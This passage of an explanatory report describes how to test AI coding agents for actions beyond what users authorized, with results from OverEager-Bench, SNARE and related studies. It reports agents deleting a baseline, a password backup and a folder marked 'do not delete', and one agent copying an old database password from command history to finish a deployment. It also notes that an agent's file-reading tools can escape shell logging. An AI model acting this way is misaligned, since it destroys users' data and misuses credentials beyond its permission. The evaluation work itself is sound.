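The software enforced the rule correctly, but the rule is too broad. By "stale", the researcher meant artifacts that nobody needs anymore, and the date an artifact was last opened is only a rough sign of that. An earlier cutoff would save this baseline but not one that has gone unopened for longer. The team could add a `keep` label and exclude artifacts that have it, which would work as long as somebody remembers to label the baseline. Until then, the agent should show the researcher the list before it deletes anything, even though the rule allows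 every deletion on it.

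## Testing a specification before use

Testing a cleanup on a copy of the bucket can reveal that it would delete the team's baseline before any real data is lost. The test shows what the agent actually changes, which reviewers can only predict from the text.

### A procedure

Suppose the researcher wants to know whether the revised cleanup request works better than the original. The test could go like this:

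1. Build a copy of the bucket and reset it before every run. It must contain no links to the live system and no live credentials. Add some awkward cases, such as an artifact opened last week and one with no owner label.
2. Before the first run, list the objects the agent may change.
3. Leave both the permitted and the forbidden path open. The agent must be able to finish the job without touching anything off limits, but its credential must also let it delete everything else.
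4. Change only the wording between versions. Keep the model, the tools, the files and the approval settings the same, and include the original request for comparison.
5. Run each version many times. After each run, compare the state of the bucket with its state beforehand and check every difference against the list.

UnderSpecBench has much the same design. In the third step, an enforced rule that blocked wrong deletions would hide the effect of the wording, so the team should turn on its enforced rules only for a second round of tests.

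The list in the second step should come from what the researcher wants, not from the wording under test. A list derived from the revised request would contain all 26 of the researcher's artifacts, including the baseline for the next experiment, and the test would count deleting the baseline as correct. If the researcher goes through the artifacts one by one, the list will probably have 25. An agent that follows the request perfectly will then wrongly delete the baseline, which shows that the request needs another condition. The scope statements that Yang and colleagues tested couldn't reveal such a gap because they came from the same answer key as the labels.

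The original, loosely worded request serves as a control. If it never leads to a wrong deletion, the test may not give the agent occasion to make that mistake, and a clean result for the new wording means little. Kaur (2026) similarly argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that interpreting a clean result on a safety test requires knowing how often the test detects the problem in a model known to have it.

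### Why task completion is the wrong score

An agent can finish a job by doing something nobody authorized. Ji and colleagues point out that an agent that force-deletes a protected branch has, in a sense, done the task. Qu and colleagues recorded a subtler case, in which a user asked Claude Code, running GLM-4.6, to deploy a service to staging. The agent searched the command history for an old database password, copied it into a settings file and ran the deployment. The deployment worked, so the run would get full marks if it were scored only on completion.

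Ranking agents by task completion rate can also put them in the wrong order. Huang and colleagues found that when the constraints in AM-Bench were ambiguous, DeepSeek's Flash model had a completion rate 5.0 percentage points higher than GLM-5.3's. But its rate of completing tasks within the rules was 12.7 points lower.

A test should still record completion, because an agent that does nothing never goes out of scope.

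### OverEager-Bench

Qu and colleagues built OverEager-Bench, a set of 500 scenarios, to measure out-of-scope actions by agents given harmless requests. They tested four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenHands) with six models, in 15 agent-model combinations and about 7,500 runs, with confirmation prompts switched off. The folder with the disposable-looking password backup is one of their examples, and three of the four agents deleted the backup.

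#### Which scenarios qualify

Each scenario has "traps", which are rules that detect particular out-of-scope actions. A scenario is useless if a careful agent triggers as many traps as a reckless one. Qu and colleagues therefore checked each candidate against three scripted behaviors: cautious, moderate and overeager. If $T$ is the set of traps that a script triggers, a scenario qualifies only when

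$$T_{\text{cautious}} \subseteq T_{\text{moderate}} \subseteq T_{\text{overeager}} \quad\text{and}\quad T_{\text{cautious}} \neq T_{\text{overeager}}$$

In one cleanup scenario, the cautious script deletes only temporary files and triggers no traps. The moderate script also deletes an old database file, which triggers one trap. The overeager script deletes two whole folders and triggers two traps. A separate check confirms that an agent can finish the task without triggering any traps.

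This is a sensible minimum, but it was easy to pass. Qu and colleagues rejected only five of 505 candidates, and all five were duplicates. A script will also trigger traps that no real agent would. In one repeat of the benchmark, no agent triggered a trap in the scenarios about administrator rights or lookalike software packages.

#### Actions that bypass the shell

Intercepting an agent's shell commands, such as `rm` for deleting a file, records only some of its actions. Coding agents also have built-in tools for reading, searching and editing files, and these never go through the shell. An agent could open a password file with its own reading tool, and a log of shell commands would not include it.

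Comparing the files before and after wouldn't catch this either, because reading a file doesn't change it. Qu and colleagues therefore combined the intercepted commands, each agent's own log of its tool calls, and snapshots of the files before and after the run. Even these miss some actions, such as a change made through a remote service that nobody is monitoring. If the agent has access to anything confidential, the researcher's test needs a log as well as the bucket's final state.

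#### Products differed more than most models

The table shows the share of runs with at least one out-of-scope action, for the three models that ran in all four products:

| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
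| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

With Sonnet 4.6 in both products, the rate differed by 26.6 points between Claude Code and OpenHands, while the largest difference between models within one product was 15.9 points. Completion rates were nearly the same everywhere, so measuring only completion would not have revealed these differences.

Qu and colleagues attribute OpenHands' low rates to its tendency to ask before continuing, but that explanation is uncertain because they had turned off its confirmation setting along with the others.

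The rates are also somewhat too high. Two people reviewed 50 runs and judged that 6 of the 25 the rules had flagged were acceptable. The false alarms came from one category, in which a badly written rule could fire on an empty folder. The reviewers found no missed cases among the other 25 runs, but they could see the automatic verdict while judging, which may have influenced them. Anyone who writes scoring rules should have somebody read a sample of runs without seeing the scores.

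### Does stating the scope spoil the test?

Qu and colleagues also ran 76 scenarios with Claude Code, each in two versions that differed only in whether they included a block of text declaring what the user consented to.

| Model in Claude Code | Scope declared | Declaration removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The paper's headline result, a rise from 0.0% to 17.1%, is for GLM-4.6, which isn't an Anthropic model. But the rate rose by at least 11.9 percentage points for all three models.

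Qu and colleagues conclude from this that declaring the scope invalidates the test. They want to know whether an agent can infer a boundary, and they argue that an agent given the declaration only matches its actions to the text. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, repeats this interpretation. Someone who writes instructions for agents could instead conclude from the same table that declaring the scope is the remedy. Yang and colleagues' reruns support that view, since they produced no out-of-scope proposals once the scope was explicit.

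Both views are reasonable because the two tests measure different things. Testing without the declaration shows whether the agent draws the boundary where the user would have drawn it, which matters to someone choosing an agent for colleagues who will type whatever comes to mind. Someone checking a specification needs to know whether the agent respects a stated boundary, so they should include the declaration in the test. The researcher needs to test the revised request with the declaration, and also to test without it to find out what happens when a teammate types "clean up the stale stuff" instead.

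The evidence doesn't fully support the claim about matching text, because an agent that understood its instructions perfectly would also do better when they included the boundary. A test could separate the two explanations by changing what the declaration protects while keeping its form. If the text permits deleting the old scripts but protects the logs, an agent that understands it should delete the scripts and keep the logs, while an agent that merely becomes cautious whenever it sees a block about consent would leave both alone.

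#### The effect may be much smaller

Stating the boundary made far less difference in the full benchmark. Claude Code with GLM-4.6 went out of scope in 14.4% of scenarios that gave no boundary and 11.8% of those that stated one. Qu and colleagues explain that the 76 pairs were hand-picked and probably more sensitive to whether the boundary was stated, while the full benchmark also varied the files, the distractions and the style of the request.

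The smaller figure is imprecise too. With about 167 scenarios in each group, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 5 points worse with the declaration to 10 points better. Results for the same agent and model also varied between sets of runs. Without the declaration, Claude Code with MiniMax-M2.7 went out of scope in 21.1% of scenarios in one set and 6.6% in another. The evidence that a declaration helps is fairly good, but the effect could be anywhere from a few points to more than fifteen.

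The 11.8% is harder to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' clean reruns. Their agents used newer models, and their statements covered every boundary that the scoring checked, while OverEager-Bench's statements may not have. But in some cases the agent plainly ignored its instructions. In one scenario with an explicit boundary, OpenHands with GLM-4.6 deleted a folder containing a file marked "do not delete".

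A team can test whether each condition in the revised request matters by removing one at a time, much as LHAW removes details from a task, and checking whether the agent makes wrong deletions.

### Searching for failures with SNARE

In *SNARE*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to provoke out-of-scope actions more effectively. They ran each of the same four products 500 times with each of five models. By their definition, 19.51% of the 10,000 runs had an out-of-scope action. The rate ranged from 4.80% for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.20% for OpenHands with GLM-5.

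The system starts with 1,000 scenarios sorted into 120 groups, by the kind of out-of-scope action and by how the text expresses permission. It then uses Thompson sampling, a method for spending a limited number of trials where they are most likely to pay off. If a group has triggered a trap $s$ times and failed to $f$ times, the system draws a random number from the distribution

$$\text{Beta}(1+s,\; 1+f)$$

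and runs scenarios from the groups with the highest draws. A group gets more runs if it often triggers traps, or if there have been too few runs to tell. Each of the 24 kinds of action gets at least 15 runs, so the search can't ignore any of them.

The system also adds pressure to each scenario. It may insert "ASAP, demo in 5 minutes" or a tempting file, such as a command history containing a cloud key.

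#### Why 19.51% is not a forecast

Qu and colleagues call the figure an "elicitation rate", and they warn that it isn't an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary work. Several choices push it up:

- The added pressure sometimes changes the permission itself. One of the phrases is "Feel free to clean up anything else", and an agent that then deletes more has some claim to be authorized, but the scoring stays the same.
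- The scoring counts any unrequested addition or deletion of a file, even one the user would have welcomed. Counting only the traps, the average rate stayed between 1.6% and 6.5% throughout the search, so the broader rule probably accounts for most of the 19.51%.
- The search favors scenarios that have already worked. This seems to have mattered least, because 360 of each combination's 500 runs went to covering every kind of action, and the trap rate didn't rise as the search went on.

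The ranking of products also differed between the two studies, although both found that the product mattered more than the model. OpenHands had the lowest rates in OverEager-Bench but the highest average in SNARE, 36.16%. With Sonnet 4.6, its rate was 1.1% in OverEager-Bench and 42.8% in SNARE. A team should test its own setup before choosing a product based on either ranking.

Even a perfectly scored test wouldn't predict ordinary use unless its tasks resembled ordinary work. Suppose an agent goes out of scope in 20% of tempting cleanups and 0.5% of other jobs, and one job in fifty is a tempting cleanup. The overall rate is then

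$$0.02 \times 20\% + 0.98 \times 0.5\% \approx 0.9\%$$

A test containing only tempting cleanups would give a rate of 20%. Such a test is useful for finding wording to fix, but not for estimating how many accidents will happen next month.

Counting developers' objections in records of real work introduces a different bias, because it misses anything the developer didn't notice or quietly fixed. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did. It found 16,118 such moments, only 11 of which involved damage that was hard to reverse. In 10.20% of the 16,118, the agent had gone beyond the stated scope on its own initiative. These roughly 1,640 cases occurred in at most 8% of the sessions, since some sessions may have had more than one. The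 10.20% also leaves out many other cases in which agents broke explicit rules.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the revised request produces no out-of-scope actions in 100 runs. If the true rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^{100}$. The highest rate that the result doesn't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 3.0\%$$

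For larger tests, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, uses this formula, and Kaur applies it to AI safety tests.

| Clean runs | Highest rate not ruled out | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 82% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 61% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | Almost none |

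An agent that fails on 1% of jobs has a better than one-in-three chance of completing a 100-run test without a failure. A test with no failures is a good reason to prefer the new wording, but it doesn't justify removing the enforced rule.

Some reports give a slightly higher limit for the same result because they use a two-sided interval. *ZeroGate* (2026) gives 0 to 3.7% for no errors in 100 inputs, and cautions that this result doesn't establish an error rate for real use.

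#### Repeats count for less

The calculation assumes independent runs, but running one request ten times isn't as informative as running ten different requests. *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark for biological data analysis, handles this by averaging the attempts at each task first and calculating its uncertainty across tasks. Kaur gives a rough correction. With $m$ runs per request and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, $n$ runs are worth about

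$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If the 100 runs are ten repeats of ten requests and the correlation is 0.1, they are worth about 53, and the limit rises from 3.0% to roughly 5.5%. The researcher should therefore vary the contents of the test bucket and the ticket numbers, as long as both wordings get the same variations.

Repeated runs can show whether an agent is consistent. On AM-Bench's incomplete tasks, Codex finished within the rules in at least one of three attempts more often than another harness, NullClaw (36.1% against 28.1%), but NullClaw did so in all three more often (12.1% against 9.7%). The second comparison matters more for permanent deletions, because a good second attempt doesn't restore what the first one deleted.

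Comparing two wordings can take many more runs if the difference in results is small. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that it takes about 9 complete runs of a benchmark per agent to detect a 2-point improvement reliably, and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. A 10-point difference may show up in a single run. If the researcher can't see a difference between two versions after a few dozen runs each, the change in wording probably doesn't have a large effect in that test.

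### What to put in the report

A rate on its own is nearly impossible to interpret. A useful test report includes at least the following:

| Item | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The full request, standing instructions and tool descriptions | Removing one block of text changed Claude Code's rate by 12 to 17 points |
| Labels | Which changes counted as out of scope, who decided, and whether the agent could have known | SNARE's broader rule probably produced most of its headline rate |
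| Model | The exact version and reasoning effort | Rates within Claude Code ranged from 11.8% to 27.7% |
| Agent product | The name, version and settings | The same model scored 1.1% in one product and 27.7% in another |
| Permission mode | Which prompts, checkers and enforced rules were on | OverEager-Bench's rates apply to sessions without confirmation prompts |
| Number of runs | How many different requests, how many repeats of each, and how many went out of scope | Zero in 20 and zero in 300 are very different results |

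Yang and colleagues add that a report on a permission checker should state what the checker could see.

A count of failures needs a clear unit. Kaur cites a safety disclosure for Anthropic's older Claude 2 model, which reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the disclosure doesn't report how many of those were harmful, so readers can't calculate how often a user would have received a harmful response. The researcher's report could have the same problem if it gave only the number of runs with a wrong deletion, because a run that deletes one of the colleague's artifacts would count the same as a run that deletes all nine.
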